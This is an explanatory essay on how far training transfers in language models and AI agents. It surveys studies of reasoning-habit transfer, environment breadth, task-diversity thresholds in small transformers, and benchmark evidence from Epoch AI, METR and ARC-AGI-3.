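With the bonus, the model solved 29 problems that it couldn't solve at the start and no longer solved 5 that it could, a change too large to be due to chance. The smaller differences between rows are less certain. The model was still unreliable, failing about 97% of single tries.

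To see what had carried over, Maniparambil and colleagues used a program to label each passage of the model's reasoning as one of nine kinds of step. Before the puzzle training, the model almost never proposed a tentative idea or backtracked on these problems. After fine-tuning, it proposed about 2.0 tentative ideas per attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut this to 0.6 and nearly eliminated backtracking, but made the chains of calculating and checking longer. The bonus restored much of the lost exploratory behavior.

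These steps are a modern version of Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements, with the advantage that a program can count them. But the counts don't prove that the steps caused the improvement. On the 16 problems that the model solved with the bonus but not with ordinary reinforcement learning, only 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained the patterns the researchers were looking for, in which the model tries and abandons ideas.

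Ren and colleagues found similar transfer from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. After Qwen3-14B was trained to imitate detailed reasoning about the game, its coding score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Fine-tuning on varied mathematics solutions without the detailed reasoning raised these scores only to 40.3% and 48.3%. The reasoning habits transferred better than the mathematical content, which is the closest match to abstraction among these results. The match is imperfect because the model learned these habits by imitating thousands of examples, whereas people can sometimes use a principle after comparing two stories.

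Habits can also cause negative transfer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the average number of strategies the model used on a question from 3.24 to 2.66. They offer a simplified mathematical model of how such preferences spread. With one training problem, the chance of choosing strategy $s$ on a new problem becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}(s \mid \text{new}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(s \mid \text{new}) \times \left(\frac{P_{\text{after}}(s \mid \text{trained})}{P_{\text{before}}(s \mid \text{trained})}\right)^{c}$$

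where $c$ measures how much the two problems have in common from the model's point of view. Suppose training raises the use of strategy A on the trained problem from 20% to 80%, and strategy B falls from 80% to 20%. If the model used each strategy half the time on a new problem and $c$ is 0.5, it will now choose A 80% of the time. That helps if A works on the new problem and hurts if only B does. Two problems can therefore seem similar to the model and still produce negative transfer, as when people who had read about an army tried to solve the radiation problem by sending the rays one after another.

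### Learning from one task to the next

Agents usually train to solve each task from scratch. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead trained them to improve over a sequence of related tasks. In one game, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes. Four buttons move it up, down, left and right, but it doesn't know which does what, and the arrangement changes with each new environment. After each task, the agent writes itself a note, which appears in its prompt for the next one. Training credits each note with the average score on the tasks that follow it, and each attempt with the average score on the current task and those that follow. Training can therefore reward a failed attempt that reveals what a button does.

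| Success rate of an 8B model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First task in a sequence | 18% | 45% |
| Fourth task | 28% | 76% |

The improvement from the first task to the fourth grew from 10 points to 31. This improvement relies on in-context learning and measures what Bransford and Schwartz called preparation for future learning. The nearest parallel is Harlow's monkeys, and the same limit applies because every grid is the same kind of puzzle.

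There is weaker evidence that this ability carries over to other kinds of tasks. Training only on the grids also raised the model's scores in a game about combining elements and in a simulated computer terminal. But in sequences of different terminal tasks, the model did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, so something other than learning from task to task must have raised its scores. Chen and colleagues advise caution about this result.

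They also trained a 27B model on sequences of tasks in three simulated science and engineering domains. It nearly matched the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max in those domains, though it had practised in all three and Qwen3.8-Max was running on a low reasoning setting. Before this training, the 27B model did worse in one domain with notes from earlier tasks than without them, so putting useful information in the prompt is evidently not enough if a model hasn't learned to use it.

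### Does a stronger starting model transfer further?

If prior knowledge works like expertise, a stronger model should gain more from the same training. Ren and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of different sizes on the same mathematics solutions. The stronger models improved in many domains. The weaker ones gained little or got worse, even at mathematics, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better. They seem to have copied the style of careful reasoning, much as physics students group problems by objects such as springs and slopes instead of by the principle involved.

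InternLM2.5-20B, a model from another family, started well behind Qwen3-14B on every test of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. Yet after training on the mathematics solutions, it gained an average of 18.7 points in coding, science and general knowledge, compared with 16.5 for Qwen3-14B and 8.3 for Qwen3-8B. A model with a lower starting score has more room to improve, so we can't tell from the gains alone which model learned more general skills.

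There is less evidence that stronger models transfer skills better when trained with reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues' 3B and 7B agents gained almost the same amount in unfamiliar environments. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that training on mathematics brought only marginal gains in coding and science, and that larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

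A model's existing knowledge may matter more for transfer than its size. According to the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), training transfers well among mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining data, but brings little benefit in abstract logic, which is rarer. This fits the human evidence that expertise helps mostly within the expert's own subject. The comparison is loose, however, because pretraining covers thousands of subjects and can give a model some expertise in nearly all of them. A task that looks like far transfer may therefore mostly require knowledge the model already has.

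## Does training on more kinds of task widen transfer?

Most of the agents described so far trained in a single environment, and none trained in more than a handful. Training in a second environment barely improved how Xi and colleagues' agents performed in unfamiliar ones. Escape velocity depends on how well agents transfer after training in hundreds or thousands of environments, and on whether a model changes how it learns once its training is broad enough.

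The idea is older than language-model agents. In December 2019 researchers at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. In some of the games, an agent had to practise on as many as 10,000 levels before it did well on new ones. DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the games as well as the levels. Its agents practised hundreds of thousands of games in a simulated three-dimensional world, and could then play some unfamiliar ones, such as hide and seek, without further training. But the games varied only within one kind of world, since the agents had the same controls and the same kind of view in every game.

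### What counts as breadth

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways developers can broaden an agent's experience: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks in the same environment, and more environments. Asking an agent to buy a lamp instead of a kettle changes only the task, while moving it to a shop with different commands changes the environment.

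Zhang and colleagues argue that only more environments can prepare an agent for unfamiliar rules. Their paper is an argument and not an experiment, but it offers a way to check whether two environments really differ:

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi}\; D\big(P(\text{record} \mid \pi, E),\; P(\text{record} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of acting, and the record is everything the agent does and observes over a fixed number of steps. $D$ measures how much the likely records differ between environments $E$ and $E'$. The distance is the largest difference that any way of acting would reveal. If it is zero, the agent can't tell the environments apart, even if their code differs.

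This catches duplicates but poorly measures how hard transfer would be. Renaming every command in a shop would make the distance large but barely change the skills needed to shop.

### From 1 environment to 400

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of environment counts, with 400 environments built by hand. Each has a program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, and harder problems have longer lists. Once the model gets 90% right at the hardest level so far, training adds a harder level. This avoids problems that the model always solves or always fails, which it would learn nothing from.

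Zeng and colleagues set 50 environments aside for testing and trained four models on increasingly large sets of other environments. Each set contained all the smaller ones. Three of the models had 1.5 billion weights and one had 7 billion.

| Environments | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | Also division, sorting and a number game |
| 16 | Also 12 more, such as finding the shortest path through a network |
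| 256 | Also 240 more, such as magic squares, integration and packing a knapsack |

All four models did better on the 50 unseen environments with each larger set of training environments. The larger sets added variety. The number of practice problems can't explain the improvement, because even the multiplication environment can generate as many as needed.

The result is weaker evidence on whether the gains level off. The sets grow from 1 environment to 4, 16 and then 256. If each step had raised scores by the same amount, the last 240 environments would have added only as much as the first 3 additions did, so the average contribution of each new environment would have fallen steeply. The experiment also can't locate a plateau or a sudden jump between 16 and 256 environments, because it has no sets in that range.

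It is also unclear how far the skills transferred. Zeng and colleagues chose the test environments at random from the same 400, so some closely resemble environments in the training sets. For example, the set of 256 includes one version of the arithmetic game Countdown, and the test includes another. Two closely related problems about matching networks are split the same way. A larger training set is more likely to include an environment similar to any given test environment, so scores could rise through near transfer alone. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, these are also closer to 400 kinds of task than to 400 environments, because in every one the model reads a question and writes an answer.

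Tests from outside the collection are more informative about far transfer. Zeng and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 136,000 problems, for over 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, until it stopped improving. They then trained it on all 400 environments and tested it on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic.

| Further training | Hours on H100 chips | Average gain, in points |
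|---|---|---|
| 400 new environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 |
| The old problems | 3,600 | 0.49 |

The new environments gave nearly seven times the gain for less than a third of the computing. They weren't designed to resemble the benchmarks, so some of the gain is probably transfer to substantially different tasks. But the model had already worked through the old problems used for comparison, and these were also varied, covering mathematics, coding, logic, science and following instructions. Fresh problems of the old kinds might have helped as well.

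A further experiment partly answers this objection by starting from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, so no problems were stale. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on the 400 environments scored about 2 points higher than the one trained on 103,000 mathematics problems. It did better at programming and logic, as expected, but also on two of the mathematics benchmarks, and about as well on the others. Neither experiment tested fewer environments, so we can't tell how much of the benefit depended on having 400.

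### The same number of problems, spread more widely

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, isolated the effect of breadth more cleanly. They trained an 8B model in two separate runs, each with 20,000 computer-generated problems. In one run, every problem was to write a program that turned given inputs into given outputs. In the other, 5,000 problems were of this kind, and the remaining 15,000 were split equally among predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and finding an input that would make a program fail a test.

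The model with mixed training did better at mathematics, which neither training run included. On a programming benchmark, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem in one try but more likely to solve it at least once in ten tries. Varied practice likewise often makes people somewhat worse at the practised task. By contrast, increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little improvement.

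Breadth therefore helped even when the number of problems was held constant. But the gain in mathematics may have come from just one of the added kinds of problem. Predicting what a program will print, for example, requires careful step-by-step calculation, which is useful in mathematics too. Sancaktar and colleagues compared the mixture with program writing and with real coding problems, but not with 20,000 problems of each of the other kinds, so they can't tell whether the gain came from variety or from one kind of problem.

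### More environments for agents

In those experiments, the model never had to deal with an unfamiliar set of tools. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *EnvFactory*. They used AI agents to build 85 simulated software services, such as a note-taking application, with a total of 842 tools. The services cover commerce, finance, travel, office work, lifestyle, research and utilities. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on these services, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They repeated the training with random selections of 50 and 75 services.

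Training on more services raised scores on a benchmark of using software tools over several turns of conversation. Scores rose more from 50 to 75 services than from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. This is weak evidence for diminishing returns because the first step added 25 services and the second only 10. If every service had contributed equally, the second gain would have been 40% of the first.

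A comparison of three collections shows that we can learn little from the number of environments alone. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks for the same two Qwen3 models after training on EnvFactory, EnvScaler or AWM.

| Training | Environments | Training tasks | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
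| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The collection with the most environments came last, and training on it slightly lowered the 8B model's average score. The three collections also differ in how their makers built the environments and trained the models. The result therefore shows that environment quality and training method can outweigh a sixfold difference in number, but not that fewer environments are better.

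The averages also hide losses. One of the four benchmarks tests customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecommunications company. EnvFactory trains agents on travel and commerce but not telecommunications. Its agents' retail scores rose at all three model sizes and their airline scores rose at two, but their telecommunications scores fell at all three, by up to 8.8 points. AWM's agents improved by about 4 points in telecommunications but got worse at the airline and retail tasks. Training in dozens or hundreds of environments evidently did not prevent negative transfer.

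### The task-diversity threshold

All these results show gradual change. The case that training on more kinds of task might at some point bring a sudden change comes from studies of much smaller models, for which researchers can create every possible task and know exactly how different any two are.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on numbers instead of text. Each task is a hidden list of weights. If the weights are 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give the answer 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The model isn't told the weights, so it has to use in-context learning, which means predicting the answer for new inputs from several example inputs and their answers. The tasks in the main experiment had eight weights and up to 16 examples,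 with some random noise in the answers.

Raventós and colleagues trained models on different numbers of tasks, then tested them on new ones. There are two sensible ways to make the predictions, and both have exact formulas. A model could memorize its $M$ training tasks and work out which of them best fits the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{memorized}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\right)$$

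Here $w^{(i)}$ is the list of weights in training task $i$, $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the inputs and answer in example $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise. A training task that fits the examples well gets a large share $p_i$ of the estimate. This is the best possible method for the training tasks but works badly on a new task that resembles none of them. Alternatively, the model could calculate the weights from the examples alone, using a standard method called ridge regression:

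$$\hat{w}_{\text{general}} = \left(X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here, $X$ and $y$ contain the inputs and answers from all the examples, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't include any training tasks, so it works equally well on tasks the model has never seen.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved as if they were using the memorizing formula. With more tasks, their predictions moved gradually towards the general one. A sharp change appeared when Raventós and colleagues trained the models for longer on the same tasks. Extra training pushed models with up to about 16,000 tasks back towards memorizing and made them worse at new tasks, but it made models with about 33,000 or more tasks better at new ones. The task-diversity threshold, the number of training tasks at which a model stops relying on those tasks and begins to solve new ones, therefore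 lies between about 16,000 and 33,000.

When Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of weights in each task from 8 to 16 and again to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, although the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. This gives some reason to hope that moderate breadth will be enough. But larger models sometimes needed more breadth. A smaller transformer had its threshold between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, and adding layers raised the threshold, presumably because a model with more capacity can memorize more tasks.

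### The number of tasks and their spread

Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The new tasks were therefore unfamiliar but not unusual, like one more randomly chosen shop for an agent trained in thousands of them. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied test tasks from a region that training left out.

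Goddard and colleagues treated each list of weights as an arrow of fixed length from the centre of a sphere, so tasks with similar weights point in similar directions. The training tasks all lay within a chosen angle of one central direction. When that angle was 15 degrees, the tasks were nearly alike, and when it was 180 degrees, they covered the whole sphere. They then tested each model on tasks at every angle from the central direction, including some that pointed almost the opposite way.

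By training 480 models with between 4 and 2,048 tasks and twelve different spreads, they separated the effects of number and spread. The models fell into three phases:

| Phase | Training tasks | New tasks within the trained range | New tasks far outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Near generalization | Many, with a narrow spread | Solves | Fails |
| Far generalization | Many, with a wide spread | Solves | Solves |

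The number of training tasks and the range they cover can't simply substitute for each other. Adding more tasks within a narrow range took models from memorizing to near generalization, but no further. Models trained on a small number of tasks spread over a wide range failed even within that range, because the tasks covered it too sparsely.

With plenty of tasks and no noise, models went from near to far generalization when the training tasks had a spread of about 120 degrees. Below that spread, a model did worse as the test tasks moved away from its training, while above it, a model did about equally well in every direction, including those not in its training. Noise in the answers raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. The threshold was about 120 degrees for models with two, three and ten layers, and the number of weights per task did not affect it either.

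A threshold of 120 degrees out of 180 may sound as if the models had seen two-thirds of the possible tasks, but it is a much larger share. For tasks with $d$ weights, the share of the sphere within an angle $\varphi$ of the centre is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\int_0^{\varphi}\sin^{d-2}\theta\,d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^{d-2}\theta\,d\theta}$$

With three weights, 120 degrees covers 75% of the sphere. The main experiment used ten weights, where 120 degrees covers about 94% and the 135 degrees needed with noise covers about 99%. About 2,000 sample tasks were enough for training, but far generalization appeared only once those samples came from nearly the whole sphere. If real work were like this, developers would need to sample almost every region of it before agents could handle the rest.

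The broadly trained models were only about as accurate as ordinary least squares, the standard textbook method, which needs ten examples to find ten unknown weights. With only a few examples, models trained on a narrow range did better than this on tasks within that range, because their training had already narrowed down the likely answers. Broad training thus let models learn new tasks from the prompt, but not from fewer examples than the task requires.

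The exact angle is specific to this experiment. When Goddard and colleagues used more complicated tasks, the change came at about 60 degrees under one way of choosing the weights and about 135 under another. They also cite experiments in which breadth didn't help. In one, the models failed on test tasks that were at right angles to all the trained ones, meaning that the test tasks depended on combinations of inputs that had never been relevant in training. An agent may face a similar problem when a new job requires an ability that none of its training environments required.

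### Why the change is sudden

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that a model can generalize even when it doesn't have too many tasks to memorize. They trained a one-layer transformer on items that each had one of two labels. The model saw 100 labelled items and then had to give the label of one of them. It could remember the label from earlier training, or it could find the item among the 100 and copy its label, which is the only method that works for new items.

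The change from memorizing to copying came at around 10,000 different items, although the part of the model that memorizes could have learned far more. Nguyen and Reddy explain the change as a race between separate parts of the network, one learning to memorize and the other to copy, that both learn from the errors that remain. If memorizing finishes first, hardly any errors remain to learn copying from, and if copying comes first, memorizing slows down sharply for the same reason. Memorizing takes longer when there are more items, while learning to copy takes about the same time, so a small increase in the number of items can be enough for the model to learn copying first.

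Their theory makes a precise prediction. They measured that the time needed to memorize $K$ items grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to $N$, the number of labelled items that the model has to search through. Setting the two times equal gives the threshold:

$$K^{*} \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

Doubling the length of the list should thus raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. In the experiments, the exponent was 1.41, very close to the prediction. The theory also predicts that small random differences in the starting weights can decide the outcome near the threshold. When Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 models near the threshold, some learned to copy fairly early and others never did, with few in between.

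Winning the race doesn't always settle the matter. With certain training settings, Nguyen and Reddy's models slowly memorized the items even after learning to copy, and eventually lost the ability to handle new ones. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a related pattern in a two-layer model that predicts sequences generated by a fixed number of random rules. They identified two thresholds:

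- With fewer rules than the lower threshold, the model memorizes them.
- Between the thresholds, it learns to handle new rules but goes back to memorizing if training continues long enough.
- Above the upper threshold, it continues to generalize.

The lower threshold depends on a race like the one Nguyen and Reddy describe. The upper one seems to depend on how many rules the model has room to store. Capacity therefore helps explain whether generalization lasts, but not whether it begins. In the middle range, the length of the general phase is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance between the number of rules and the upper threshold, so halving that distance makes the phase last about four times as long.

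### From toy tasks to real work

The toy experiments are good evidence that developers who add environments should consider their range as well as their number. Training on a thousand more online shops might make an agent excellent at using unfamiliar shops without improving its laboratory work. EnvFactory's losses in telecommunications are consistent with this, although a few benchmark scores can't confirm it.

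The thresholds themselves are much harder to apply to human work. In the toy experiments, all the tasks have the same form, and the researchers can draw them evenly from a space they know completely. Nobody has described human work that completely. There is no agreed way to measure how different bookkeeping is from plumbing, or to tell whether a company's training covers 20% of the relevant range or 94%. Raventós and colleagues note that it is similarly unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and measure their diversity. Nguyen and Reddy add that memorizing and generalizing often can't be clearly distinguished in natural tasks, and that a large model may contain many competing parts instead of two.

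We can't use the threshold of 33,000 toy tasks to judge whether 400 RLVE environments are too few either, because each toy task is a single list of weights, while one environment can generate endless problems. The toy models also started with random parameters, whereas an agent starts with what it learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning begins, the agent may already have passed a threshold for some kinds of task and be far short of one for others.

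That could also explain why the environment counts show only gradual gains. If an agent crossed a separate threshold for each family of tasks, each at a different breadth of training, its average over 50 test environments would rise smoothly even though every change was abrupt. The gradual gains are equally compatible with no thresholds, since the accumulation of near transfer would be enough to produce them.

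Researchers could adapt Raventós and colleagues' method to tell these apart. They could hold a set of environments fixed, train agents on it for longer, and see whether scores in one family of held-out environments rise or fall, then repeat this with broader sets. If there is a threshold, extra training would lower the held-out scores when the training set is narrower than a certain breadth and raise them when it is broader. Liu and colleagues' results look like the harmful side of such a threshold, since doubling the training in Sokoban alone increased the average loss elsewhere. No agent experiment described here has found the breadth at which that effect reverses.

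## Do newer frontier models generalize further than older ones?

Newer frontier models succeed at many tasks that older ones failed, including some that nobody seems to have trained them for. Each generation may transfer its skills further than the last. But companies also train each generation on more kinds of task, so fewer tasks are unfamiliar to it.

Suppose a model can do a task if the task's distance $d$ from the nearest training task is smaller than the model's generalization radius $r$. The margin is $m = r - d$, and from one generation to the next it changes by

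$$\Delta m = \Delta r - \Delta d$$

If a new model's margin on a task is 3 units larger than its predecessor's, its radius may have grown by 3 units, or its developers may have added a training task 3 units closer to the tested one. Only a growing radius would be evidence for escape velocity. Test scores roughly indicate the margin, but nobody can work out the distance without the training data, which companies don't disclose. In the small-model experiments, researchers chose the training tasks and knew which tests were new, but outsiders have to guess which tests are new to a frontier model.

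### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on unrelated ones, as we would expect if training in one field improves performance in many others. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. For comparison, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

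The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on this pattern. It combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, on which Epoch AI gives models higher scores for doing better on harder benchmarks. In its basic form, the method predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's general capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. One number per model has to account for all its scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it does so very well, using an earlier version with 39 benchmarks.

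The index is still rising. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The newsletter's November 11 issue reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169.

Part of the correlation comes from comparing models of different ages. If children aged 5 to 15 took tests in reading, arithmetic and running, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of the same effect among AI models, since those released years apart differ on almost any task.

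Models' scores in two fields can be correlated without any transfer between the fields. Suppose a company trains its models separately in law and programming, and neither kind of training helps with the other. If it expands both every year, three successive models might score 20, 40 and 60 in each field. The correlation would be perfect although nothing had transferred. A correlation among models of the same age would not show far transfer either. Companies that compete for the same customers have good reason to train on the same broad range of skills, so a general factor could reflect how widely they train.

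Psychologists face a similar problem with people, whose scores may reflect general ability or what they have learned. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. A model that can do thousands of things may have learned them separately.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* lists analyses that found one, two and three factors, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models were tested. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second factor was "Claudiness", a pattern associated with Anthropic's models. This suggests that a company's training choices affect which skills its models have.

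People don't fit on the same scale as AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can rank both people and models correctly, so the factor that ranks AI models probably isn't the one that ranks people.

A better test of transfer compares skills that companies have targeted with skills they probably haven't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have explicitly targeted both, and computers can easily check the answers. But progress had not sped up on WeirdML, where models solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning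 didn't focus on that kind of setup.

If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improved everything else equally, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. Epoch AI found no such speedup, which is weak evidence against very broad transfer. It had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so it could easily have missed a change. Transfer could also have been raising WeirdML scores at a steady rate all along.

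### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

In 2025 METR compared horizons across fields using nine existing benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

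$$P(\text{success}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{\beta(\log_2 t - \log_2 h)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon, $c$ is the chance of guessing the right answer, and $\beta$ is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, $\beta$ averaged about 0.6. If guessing is impossible, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

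Time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Those for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The time horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. Growth showed no clear signs of levelling off in any of the fields.

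Similar growth in so many fields could come from a growing generalization radius, or from companies training on one field after another and getting to computer use later. METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve on them through reinforcement learning. The benchmarks also leave out most of the key skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Tesla's slower progress is weak evidence about transfer in language models, because its driving system is a separate product trained for one job.

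A single weak skill can also make a model look worse at a whole field than it is. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark of the same name, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. Teaching a model to click accurately could therefore greatly lengthen its time horizon without improving its planning.

Task length only partly explains which tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Something other than length must separate these tasks. It may be how similar they are to the model's training, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

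METR's newest results cover more work that computers can't easily score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

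Their results on tasks that require judgement are worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at judgement tasks too. At designing tests, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below" it.

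This improvement could be far transfer from mathematics and programming to judgement. Companies may also have trained judgement directly, for example by paying specialists to grade answers. We can't separate these explanations using the METR results, and few tasks cover judgement.

Comparing time horizons also has statistical problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon for computer use was only a minute or two in 2025, so if the same pattern holds there, it could grow quickly for a while without much improvement in the models.

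The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

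Tests on companies' own work suggest that success on checkable tasks carries over only partly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on real tasks at the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the ratios are uncertain. Real work also often depends on knowledge of a particular company, which a model may lack even if it generalizes well.

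In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) ran a similar test using tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% by the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. In a February trial, AI had failed every task set by an Epoch AI researcher. The two trials used different tasks, so their results don't give a rate of improvement. But it is unlikely anyone had trained the models on Epoch AI's internal work.

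### Games that models haven't seen

A more direct way to test generalization is to invent tasks that no model could have practised. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games, which require no specialist knowledge.

Frontier models at first scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored low, since the model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The low scores were partly due to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. OpenAI tripled the scores by letting the model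 keep its earlier reasoning and by condensing long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how large this effect is in the next generation of models. The standard harness lets the model carry notes forward, and the alternative also keeps the model's earlier reasoning.

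| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's weights are identical in all eight tests. Better memory alone raised scores by 36 to 60 points, so anyone comparing generations has to use the same harness for both. Even under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did well on a test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly weeks earlier. By December the test could measure little further improvement. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the harness that keeps earlier reasoning.

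GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. These results are the best evidence so far that in-context learning has improved. They also come close to the measurement needed to assess escape velocity, because action counts reflect how much experience a model needs with something new.

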